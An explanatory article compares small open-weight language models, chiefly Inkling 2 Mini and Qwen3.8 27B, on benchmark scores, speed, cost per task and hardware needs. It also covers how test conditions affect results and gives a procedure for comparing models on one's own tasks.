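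A smaller file doesn't always make a model much faster. On an RTX 4090, cutting Inkling 2 Mini's file from 22.9GB to 13.9GB raised its speed only from 57 to 59.7 tokens per second.

Tom's Hardware warns that tests with short prompts can make a computer look faster than it will be in real work. An M5 Ultra Mac Studio generated 83.4 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of context and 56.2 with 32,000. Longer prompts have an even larger effect on the wait before the first token. For Qwen3.8 27B on an RTX 5090, FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* reports a wait of about 0.1 seconds for a prompt of 508 tokens, 26 seconds for 122,000 and 90 seconds for 243,000, so roughly doubling the prompt from 122,000 tokens more than tripled the wait.

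Some published speeds are totals for several requests. An ASUS computer had the highest speed for Qwen3.8 27B in StorageReview's tests, 40.0 tokens per second, but it was serving eight requests at once, so each got only about 5. At that rate, the output for an average task would take about six hours. The Corsair computer's 19.8 tokens per second for one user is much better for someone working alone.

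Claims from companies that sell or promote a product also need checking. EXO reported 210 tokens per second on an M5 Ultra Mac Studio, but the same type of computer reached 83.4 in an independent test. EXO didn't give the quantization or context length, so it isn't clear how comparable the two results are.

The most important measure is the time per finished task, which can be long even when a model generates tokens quickly. Suppose one model takes 15 minutes per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, while another takes 40 minutes and succeeds three-quarters of the time. The first takes an average of 60 minutes per success, and the second about 53.

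Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini generates about 200 tokens per second on two RTX 3090 cards, fast enough to write the average output in 13 minutes. But in an independent test of real coding work, the model ranked below Qwen3.8 27B because it read the code without editing any files.

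## Checking the tie on individual benchmarks

By Thinking Machines' own figures, Inkling 2 Mini is somewhat better than Qwen3.8 27B at fixing software and using tools, but worse in long conversations and at following instructions with many conditions. Most of the gaps are small, and differences in test conditions could account for some of them.

### Artificial Analysis' results test by test

Artificial Analysis ran both models on the same nine tests with the same instructions and graders, so its results for each test are better evidence than scores from two different companies. It charts these results at the end of its launch article.

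Qwen3.8 27B passed one of its 210 attempts at Terminal-Bench-Science, which earned it about 0.07 of its 20 points, so its lead over Inkling 2 Mini on this test can't be larger than that. Inkling 2 Mini would need 14 more passes than Qwen3.8 27B to lead by a full point. Most open-weight models score below 10% on this test, so any lead for Inkling 2 Mini is probably worth less than 1.5 points.

Large differences can cancel out even within one category. Inkling 2 Small, the larger model in the same family, has a similar total to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort. Artificial Analysis gives Inkling 2 Small 25% on FrontierCode and Claude 11%, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Inkling 2 Small has 13% and Claude 30%. The FrontierCode gap is worth 2.1 index points (14% × 15) and the Terminal-Bench gap 1.7 (17% × 10), so the two models' coding points differ by only 0.4.

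A moderate lead in one category also has little effect on the total. If Inkling 2 Mini led Qwen3.8 27B by 6 percentage points on both coding tests, it would gain 1.5 index points. Trailing by an average of 2 percentage points on the other seven tests would cancel that gain. So Thinking Machines could have the better coding model, as it claims, even though the two models tie at 20.

### Coding

Thinking Machines published a table comparing Inkling 2 Mini with Qwen3.8 27B and three other models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini: Coding-Modell für den Laptop*, reproduces these scores from it:

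| Benchmark | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B | Inkling 2 Mini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 48.2% | 42.2% | 6.0 points |
| MCP Atlas | 82.7% | 77.3% | 5.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 77.8% | 1.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 71.6% | 73.0% | −1.4 points |

DeepSWE measures the percentage of software engineering tasks that a model resolves when working as an agent. Inkling 2 Mini leads by six points, the largest lead in the table. A tester would need about 550 independent attempts per model to be fairly sure that a gap this size isn't due to chance.

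SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users reported in real open-source projects. The model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Inkling 2 Mini's score of 79.2% corresponds to 396 problems and Qwen3.8 27B's 77.8% to 389, a difference of seven. If each model made one attempt per problem, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. The problems and their solutions are public, so either model may have seen some of them in training.

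Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the command-line test in the Intelligence Index, is the only coding test in the table on which Qwen3.8 27B leads. The gap is 1.4 points, or little more than one of the test's 89 tasks. Thinking Machines says that no other comparable model beats Inkling 2 Mini on the coding benchmarks where Qwen3.8 27B is ahead.

SWE-bench Pro v2 also tests models on changing existing software. Thinking Machines charted results for a hard subset of 51 tasks. Inkling 2 Mini scored 77.9% on this subset, according to Unsloth, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B. Since 77.9% of 51 is 39.7, the score must be an average over several attempts. Four attempts per task would fit, with 159 passes out of 204. Repeated attempts reduce chance variation on these tasks, but 51 tasks is still a small sample, and a different selection of equally hard tasks could easily change the score by 6 points.

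*Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) lists two more coding tests on which the company says its model scores higher. SWE-bench Multilingual has problems in several programming languages, and Vibe Code Bench tests whether a model can build a working web application from a description.

Inkling 2 Mini leads on most of these tests, so it may have a small advantage in coding. But the tests overlap in what they measure, and Thinking Machines chose which ones to publish, so these results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

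### Tool use, search and the Vals Index

MCP Atlas tests whether a model can find and use the right tools for a request. It is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other programs. A request might require looking up a customer in one program and checking the customer's orders in another. Inkling 2 Mini failed 17.3% of the tasks, about a quarter fewer than Qwen3.8 27B, which failed 22.7%.

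Thinking Machines also reports that Inkling 2 Mini leads open-weight models of similar size on two search tests, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. In BrowseComp, a model has to find hard-to-find facts on the web. DeepSearchQA has research questions that take many searches to answer, and Ollama lists Inkling 2 Mini's score on it as 85.3%. Results on such tests depend partly on the search engine and on how much of each page the model receives, so a less capable model can score higher if it has a better search tool.

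The benchmarking company Vals AI publishes the Vals Index, a rival to the Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Mini scores 46.5% on version 2.2, which Thinking Machines describes as the highest score for an open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. That puts it ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, although the two models tie on the Intelligence Index.

The choice of tests could explain why the two indexes disagree. When Vals AI (2026) evaluated the first Inkling in July, its index included SWE-bench Verified, Vibe Code Bench and two finance tests, CorpFin and Finance Agent. Inkling 2 Mini leads Qwen3.8 27B on the two coding tests in the company's comparison, and Ollama describes finance as one of the model's intended uses. Artificial Analysis gives half the weight in its index to science and general questions, where Inkling 2 Mini has no such reported advantage.

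### Instructions, knowledge and vision

According to Cornelißen, Thinking Machines concedes that Qwen3.8 27B does better in chats with many turns and on instructions with many conditions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a report in under 200 words, in the past tense, without customer names, and with the costs in a table. A model that meets only three of these conditions has not done what the user asked.

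This weakness could lower Inkling 2 Mini's score on GDP.pdf, where an answer has to meet every criterion. A model with a 97% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would meet them all about 67% of the time (0.97¹³), while one with a 95% chance would do so about 51% of the time. The criteria aren't really independent, but the calculation shows how a slightly less careful model could score much lower.

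The two models should be close in factual knowledge, since they have almost the same number of total parameters. Thinking Machines says its model's score on AA-Omniscience is in line with those of other models its size.

Two models that know about the same amount can get different scores if one guesses more often. Artificial Analysis reports that the share of correct answers rose only from 32% for Inkling Small to 34% for Inkling 2 Small, while the hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%. At the current weights, the extra correct answers add 0.2 index points and the drop in hallucination adds 1.7.

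For vision, Ollama lists Inkling 2 Mini at 76.5% on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a particular button or other item in a screenshot, and at 92.8% on OmniDocBench, which tests how accurately a model reads document pages. These results suggest that Inkling 2 Mini can operate software and read scanned documents, but they don't show whether it does either better than Qwen3.8 27B.

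### How test conditions change the scores

A benchmark score can depend a lot on who runs the test. Thinking Machines reported 63.8% for the first Inkling model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the company's own harness, as Raschka notes. Vals AI measured 47.57% over three full trials (127 passes in 267 attempts). The 16-point gap is more than ten times the gap between Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B on the same test.

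Both testers used a temperature of 1 and a reasoning effort of 0.99, and both allowed up to 256,000 tokens, so these settings don't explain the gap. A difference this large is also unlikely to be due to chance. The harness is the most likely cause, though the testers may also have used different time limits or computers.

A harness affects the score by determining which tools a model has, how much of a long error message it can read, and what happens when it formats a command incorrectly. One harness might return an error and let the model try again, while another ends the attempt. Aleinikov describes Inkling 2 Mini's 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified as a "bash-only" result, meaning the model had only a command line. If Qwen3.8 27B had special tools for searching and editing files when it scored 77.8%, the comparison would understate Inkling 2 Mini's lead.

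Time limits favour the model with the faster host. Artificial Analysis' November figures imply that Inkling 2 Mini could write about 253,000 tokens in 15 minutes and Qwen3.8 27B about 43,000. Qwen3.8 27B could therefore fail a task under such a limit simply because its host was slow. A token limit would favour the model that writes less, usually Qwen3.8 27B.

The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed per task. If a tester counted a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeded, a model that passes 42.2% of single attempts could score as high as 81% (1 − 0.578³). The real figure would be lower because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, but a score for the best of several attempts still shouldn't be listed beside an average of single attempts.

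Thinking Machines warns under its coding charts that "evaluation setups vary by model." Qwen3.8 27B's 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 matches the figure Alibaba reports, so Thinking Machines probably copied it rather than running the model. Raschka cautioned that small gaps across different setups made the first Inkling's results hard to interpret, and the same applies here. The 1.4-point differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified are too small to show that either model is better. The leads of 5 to 6 points on DeepSWE and MCP Atlas are more substantial, but a different harness could still erase them.

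Press coverage can make it harder to tell who ran a test. Faisal attributes the $0.59 and nine minutes per task to Thinking Machines, but these figures come from Artificial Analysis. Cornelißen writes, a day after the release, that there were no independent measurements yet, although Artificial Analysis had already published its own.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Alibaba reports a score of 61.7% for Qwen3.8 27B on SWE-bench Pro. Inkling 2 Mini's score of 77.9% is for the hard subset of version 2. The two models worked on different sets of tasks, so the 16-point difference between their scores isn't meaningful.

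The same problem arises with Terminal-Bench, whose version 4.0 is much harder than version 2.1. Inkling 2 Mini scores 71.6% on version 2.1, while Inkling 2 Small scores 13% on version 4.0, even though Inkling 2 Small is 11 points ahead on the Intelligence Index.

Alibaba also reports 89.2% for Qwen3.8 27B on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test that Artificial Analysis dropped in September. The test has 198 questions, so the standard deviation of a single run is about 2.2 points at that score. If two models each took the test once under the same conditions, their scores would have to differ by about 6 points to show a clear difference. Harder tests such as CritPt and HLE-Diamond are more useful for comparing the two models' reasoning.

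### Independent tests since the release

Besides Artificial Analysis' comparison, smaller tests can add information about particular kinds of work.

SvelteBench tests how well models write code for Svelte, a framework for building web interfaces. Inkling 2 Mini scored 97.8% through Thinking Machines' service and 94.4% as a 4-bit copy running in Ollama. Most scores on the leaderboard are about 1.1 points apart, which suggests 90 attempts per model. The hosted version would then have passed 88 and the local copy 85, a difference chance could easily produce.

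This test is too easy to show which of two good models is better. Thirty-nine models have perfect scores, including Gemma 4 31B, which Inkling 2 Mini beats on DeepSWE. Inkling 2 Mini also scores slightly above Inkling 2 Small, at 96.7%, though the larger model is far ahead on the Intelligence Index. The tasks are also short. The local copy averaged 1,526 tokens per answer, about 1% of what Inkling 2 Mini writes for an average task in the index. But SvelteBench shows that a compressed copy on a home computer can still handle small, well-defined coding jobs.

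The coding test that Botmonster Tech reported is closer to everyday work. Inkling 2 Mini failed to edit any files in that test, which could be due to a weakness in the model or to an agent program that didn't yet handle the new model's commands correctly. Running the same tasks in a second agent program would help show which. The cause makes no practical difference to someone who uses the same program as the tester.

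### Testing both models on one's own tasks

Someone choosing between the two models can learn more from a small test on their own work than from a 1.4-point gap on a public benchmark. Cornelißen recommends testing on a real task from one's own code instead of a demonstration project. The procedure below extends this to a set of tasks.

1. Choose about 30 tasks before running either model, and decide how to judge each one. For a coding task, this could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. For written work, someone who doesn't know which model produced which answer should do the grading. Past tasks with known solutions work well, as long as the solutions aren't where the model can find them.

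2. Use the same agent program for both models. Ollama can connect Inkling 2 Mini to Claude Code and OpenCode, two programs that let a model read and edit files. Start by asking each model to change one line in a file, and check that the file has changed. This takes a minute and would reveal the kind of failure in the Botmonster Tech report.

3. Give both models the same tools, context length and time limit. Unsloth's example for llama.cpp sets the context to 32,768 tokens, which is too short for many long tasks. Use copies with similar precision, such as 4 bits for both.

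4. Set the temperature and similar options to the values that each maker recommends. For Inkling 2 Mini, Unsloth lists a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0, which means that the model can choose from all possible tokens. Write down the reasoning effort, and if possible run each model at two levels.

5. Run every task three times with each model, starting from the same files each time. That makes 90 runs per model. If the tasks were as long as those in the Intelligence Index, 90 runs through the makers' services would cost about $53 for Inkling 2 Mini and $318 for Qwen3.8 27B, so shorter tasks may be more practical.

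6. Record whether each run succeeded, how many tokens the model read and wrote, and how long the run took. Include the failed runs when calculating the time per success.

7. Compare the models task by task. Call a task solved if at least two of its three runs succeed, and count the tasks that only one model solved. Suppose Inkling 2 Mini alone solves eight tasks and Qwen3.8 27B alone solves three. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence. A split of nine to one would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If the split is close, the time per success is a better basis for choosing.

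## Placing Inkling 2 Mini among small open-weight models

When Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, its score of 20 on the Intelligence Index tied with two other models for the highest among small open-weight models. Two weeks later, on 4 December, Alibaba released Qwen4 35B A3B, which scores 25 and costs slightly less per task.

### Small models on the same index

Artificial Analysis groups open-weight models by total parameters. According to its *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, small models have 4 to 40 billion, medium models up to 150 billion, and large models more than 150 billion. In a name such as "35B A3B", the A stands for "active", so the model has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

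| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B A3B (xhigh) | 35, or 57 with extra parts | 3.8 | 25 | about 206,000 (estimate) | $0.55 | 300 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 | 5.4 | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 | 300 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 | 33 | 20 | 158,000 | – | 299 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 20 | 110,000 | $3.53 | – |
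| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36 | about 4 | 14 | 96,000 | – | 275 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 | 2.8 | 11 | 84,000 | – | 264 |
| Muse Glimmer (high) | 30 | 30 | 6 | about 26,000 (estimate) | – | 268 |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 36 | 3 | – | – | – | 260 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 | 30.7 | – | – | – | 253 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | about 26 | about 4 | – | – | – | – |

The scores come from version 5 of the index and its minor updates, and Qwen3.8 27B's score stayed at 20 throughout. Dashes mark missing figures. Nanbeige4.3-33B has no cost figure because no company is known to offer it as a service to the public.

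Artificial Analysis also publishes the Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini both score 300 on this index, according to a German version of Artificial Analysis' comparison page, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. Qwen4's five-point lead on the Intelligence Index is too large to be chance, but it may depend on which tests are included and how they are weighted.

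The Progress Index can't fill in the missing scores. Muse Glimmer is ahead of MiniCPM5 on the Progress Index but behind it on the Intelligence Index. Progress Index values also change over time. Nanbeige4.3-33B had 306 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, and 299 in early December.

### How Qwen4 35B A3B compares

A Chinese news report, 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), gives the new model's score and cost. Its output can be estimated from the time per task and the speed of Alibaba's service, which Artificial Analysis lists as 14.9 minutes and 230 tokens per second:

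14.9 × 60 × 230 ≈ 206,000 tokens

The same calculation gives 153,000 tokens for Inkling 2 Mini and 84,000 for MiniCPM5, both within 1% of the published figures. Qwen4 35B A3B therefore seems to generate about 35% more tokens than Inkling 2 Mini and 87% more than Qwen3.8 27B. This is surprising, because Alibaba says the Qwen4 models need fewer steps per task and reason more briefly at each step. Alibaba's claim may be true of other tasks or of the larger Qwen4 models.

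Qwen4 35B A3B also seems to use more tokens per task than Inkling 2 Mini. Alibaba's blended price per token, as calculated by Artificial Analysis, is 45% lower than Thinking Machines', but a task costs only 7% less.

Inkling 2 Mini is no longer faster than the newest Qwen model. Its time per task rose from 9.0 minutes at launch to 14.8 in early December as its service slowed, but it was still about twice as fast as Qwen3.8 27B, which by then took 27.9 minutes.

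### How Nanbeige4.3-33B reaches the same score

Nanbeige is the research team of BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment platform. *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) shows the team's model tying with Qwen3.8 27B but with very different strengths. The last column of the table below multiplies each difference by the test's weight.

| Test | Nanbeige4.3-33B | Qwen3.8 27B | Effect on Nanbeige's total |
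|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30% | 6% | +2.4 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 16% | 4% | +1.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 82% | 71% | +0.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 53% | 48% | +0.3 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1,162 Elo | 1,391 Elo | −1.7 |
| HLE-Diamond | 7% | 15% | −0.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 11% | 15% | −0.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 12% | 17% | −0.5 |

Nanbeige4.3-33B gains about 4.4 points on the first four rows and loses about 3.6 on the others. The table omits the remaining two tests, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench-Science. Nanbeige is probably the better choice for administering a server, and Qwen3.8 27B for writing business reports. Unlike Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B, Nanbeige can't read images.

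### What the Pareto frontier means

A model is on the Pareto frontier for score and size if no other model beats it on one without losing on the other. Three models from the first table show how this works for total parameters:

- MiniCPM5 has 15 billion parameters and scores 11.
- Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion and scores 20.
- Muse Glimmer has 30 billion and scores 6.

Muse Glimmer is not on the frontier, because MiniCPM5 and Inkling 2 Mini are both smaller and score higher. Those two can both be on it, since one is smaller and the other scores higher. The frontier therefore includes models of very different quality, and being on it doesn't make a model the best choice for a particular user.

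When Inkling 2 Mini launched, Artificial Analysis placed it on the frontier for total parameters, active parameters and compute. Qwen4 35B A3B changes two of these results.

| Measure | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen4 35B A3B | Is Inkling 2 Mini still on the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.4 billion | 35 or 57 billion | Yes |
| Effective active parameters | 5.4 billion | 3.8 billion | No |
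| Unique active parameters | 3.1 or 3.4 billion | 3.8 billion | Yes |
| Compute (parameter uses per task) | 0.82 quadrillion | about 0.78 quadrillion | Probably not |

**Total parameters.** Inkling 2 Mini stays on this frontier because every model in the table with an equal or higher score is larger, though Qwen3.8 27B is larger by only 0.6 billion parameters. Small differences in score can also determine which models are on the frontier. Artificial Analysis included Nanbeige4.3-33B in early November, although Qwen3.8 27B had the same rounded score with 6 billion fewer parameters. Nanbeige's unrounded score must have been slightly higher, by an amount that chance could easily produce.

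Whether Inkling 2 Mini is on the frontier of score against active parameters depends on how its looped layers are counted. If each stored parameter counts only once, it stays on the frontier. If each pass through the loop counts, Qwen4 35B A3B has a higher score with fewer active parameters, about 3.8 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*), and Inkling 2 Mini drops off. Counting each pass is the better measure of computation, so Inkling 2 Mini should come off the frontier.

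The choice of count also affects how other models rank. In early December, Artificial Analysis (2026) named MiniCPM5, which scored 11, the best open-weight model that uses fewer than 4 billion parameters per token. Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20, would have ranked above it if Artificial Analysis had used Inkling 2 Mini's unique count of 3.1 billion. Two days later, Qwen4 35B A3B became the best model in this group under either count.

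**Compute.** Qwen4 35B A3B produces longer output than Inkling 2 Mini but has fewer active parameters, so by this estimate it uses about 5% less compute. The estimate relies on rounded figures, so a difference this small may not be real. But Qwen4 also scores five points higher, and there is no sign that Inkling 2 Mini has a large enough compute advantage to make up for that.

### Qwen4's extra parameters

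Qwen lists 57 billion parameters for Qwen4 35B A3B on the model's download page. The 35 billion in the name covers only the main language model. Another 20 billion are n-gram embeddings, a large table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens, and 2 billion help it predict several tokens at once.

If all 57 billion parameters are counted, the model would belong in Artificial Analysis' medium class. But the lookup table adds almost no computation and doesn't have to be in main memory. 智东西 reports that a 3-bit copy needs 18GB of memory and 20GB of space on a solid-state drive. So 35 billion is closer to the relevant size for someone deciding whether the model fits on a laptop.

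### The claim to lead models under 100 billion parameters

Thinking Machines claims that Inkling 2 Mini leads every open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion total parameters on benchmarks such as DeepSWE and the Vals Index.

The company's DeepSWE chart includes six rival models: Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B A4B, Muse Glimmer, Ripple-65B (a preview version) and Recursive Flint. The chart leaves out Nanbeige4.3-33B, which had come out 15 days earlier, and the K2 Horizon models, which Artificial Analysis already listed. It also leaves out Qwen3.6 35B A3B, although the company's SWE-bench Pro chart includes it.

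The chart shows "reported" scores, so these models may be missing because nobody had published a DeepSWE result for them. Nanbeige4.3-33B is the most important omission. It does much better than Qwen3.8 27B on terminal tasks but worse on FrontierCode, which is more like DeepSWE, so it might not have beaten Inkling 2 Mini. The evidence supported a lead over the six models in the chart, but not over every model under 100 billion parameters.

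Qwen4 35B A3B has since overtaken Inkling 2 Mini on DeepSWE. Alibaba reports a score of 61.8%, which is 13.6 points higher. The model has well under 100 billion parameters, even counting its lookup table. In Alibaba's own comparison, it beats Inkling 2 Mini on 11 of 12 benchmarks and ties on the other.

A different harness could account for much of a 13.6-point gap, as the first Inkling's results on Terminal-Bench showed. FrontierCode, another coding test, also suggests a smaller improvement. Qwen4 35B A3B scores 16.1% on it, barely above Qwen3.8 27B's 15%, although it leads that model by almost 20 points on DeepSWE. Still, Artificial Analysis ran its own tests of Qwen4 and Inkling 2 Mini and also found Qwen4 ahead overall. The DeepSWE part of Thinking Machines' claim is now out of date, but the Vals Index part may still hold, since Alibaba didn't report results for that index.

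### Larger and closed models

Inkling 2 Mini is a long way behind the best open-weight models. Artificial Analysis gives its larger relative, Inkling 2 Small, a score of 31 at $1.18 per task, exactly twice Inkling 2 Mini's cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33 in early November, the highest of the open-weight models compared here. On DeepSWE, Thinking Machines lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.0% and Inkling 2 Small at 72.1%.

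Even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may not be the strongest open-weight model. It solved an average of 55.25 of the 69 tasks on PMPP-Hard, a test of speeding up programs for graphics chips, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 60.5.

Few people can run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Inkling 2 Small at home. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion total parameters, so it would need about 276GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Inkling 2 Small would need about 297GB at the same precision.

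For people who don't mind using a hosted service, the closed GPT-6 Luna is a better choice on these figures than any of the small models. At maximum effort it scores 28 for $0.15 per task, which is eight points more than Inkling 2 Mini at a quarter of the cost, and three points more than Qwen4 35B A3B at about 27% of the cost.

Running Inkling 2 Mini at home is unlikely to save money compared with GPT-6 Luna. At a saving of $0.15 per task, a $3,000 computer bought for this purpose would pay for itself after 20,000 tasks, even if the electricity were free. A GB10 would take an estimated 37 minutes per task, or about 17 months of continuous use for all 20,000. The calculation is more favourable for someone who already owns a suitable computer.

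### Reasons to run a small open-weight model

People who choose a small open-weight model over GPT-6 Luna therefore need a reason other than price or score.

Privacy is one reason to run a model locally. A lawyer with confidential files or a clinic with patient records may not be allowed to send them to another company. If the model runs on their own computer, the files can stay there. Using Inkling 2 Mini through Thinking Machines' service still sends the text to another company.

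A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship or at a remote research site. But it can't search the web offline, which matters for Inkling 2 Mini in particular because Thinking Machines says the model makes up for its limited knowledge by using search and tools. A user who needs facts offline would have to store reference documents on the same computer. Web searches can also reveal confidential information, so a lawyer might have to turn them off even with a connection.

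Companies with a narrow, repetitive task may want to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). An insurer could use several thousand past claims to teach a model its categories. Thinking Machines offers fine-tuning of Inkling 2 Mini through its Tinker service, and people with the right hardware can do it themselves. A fine-tuned small model could outperform GPT-6 Luna on such a task despite its lower general score, but the insurer would have to test this.

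Control over versions matters most to researchers and to companies that have to document how their software works. The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, but a downloaded copy stays the same, so a researcher can repeat an experiment a year later with the same parameters.

Qwen4 35B A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local use, shares most of these advantages. It has the same Apache 2.0 licence and a higher score. Inkling 2 Mini's main advantage over Qwen4 35B A3B is that it needs less memory. At 3 bits, Inkling 2 Mini takes 13 to 15GB instead of 18GB, so it can run on a 16GB graphics card.

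Inkling 2 Mini may also finish sooner on some home computers. One user ran a 4-bit copy of Qwen4 35B A3B on an RTX 3090 at 123.3 tokens per second. At that speed, its estimated average output would take about 28 minutes. Inkling 2 Mini would take 17 minutes at its fastest listed speed on the same card. The two tests used different software, and the new model had been out for less than a day.
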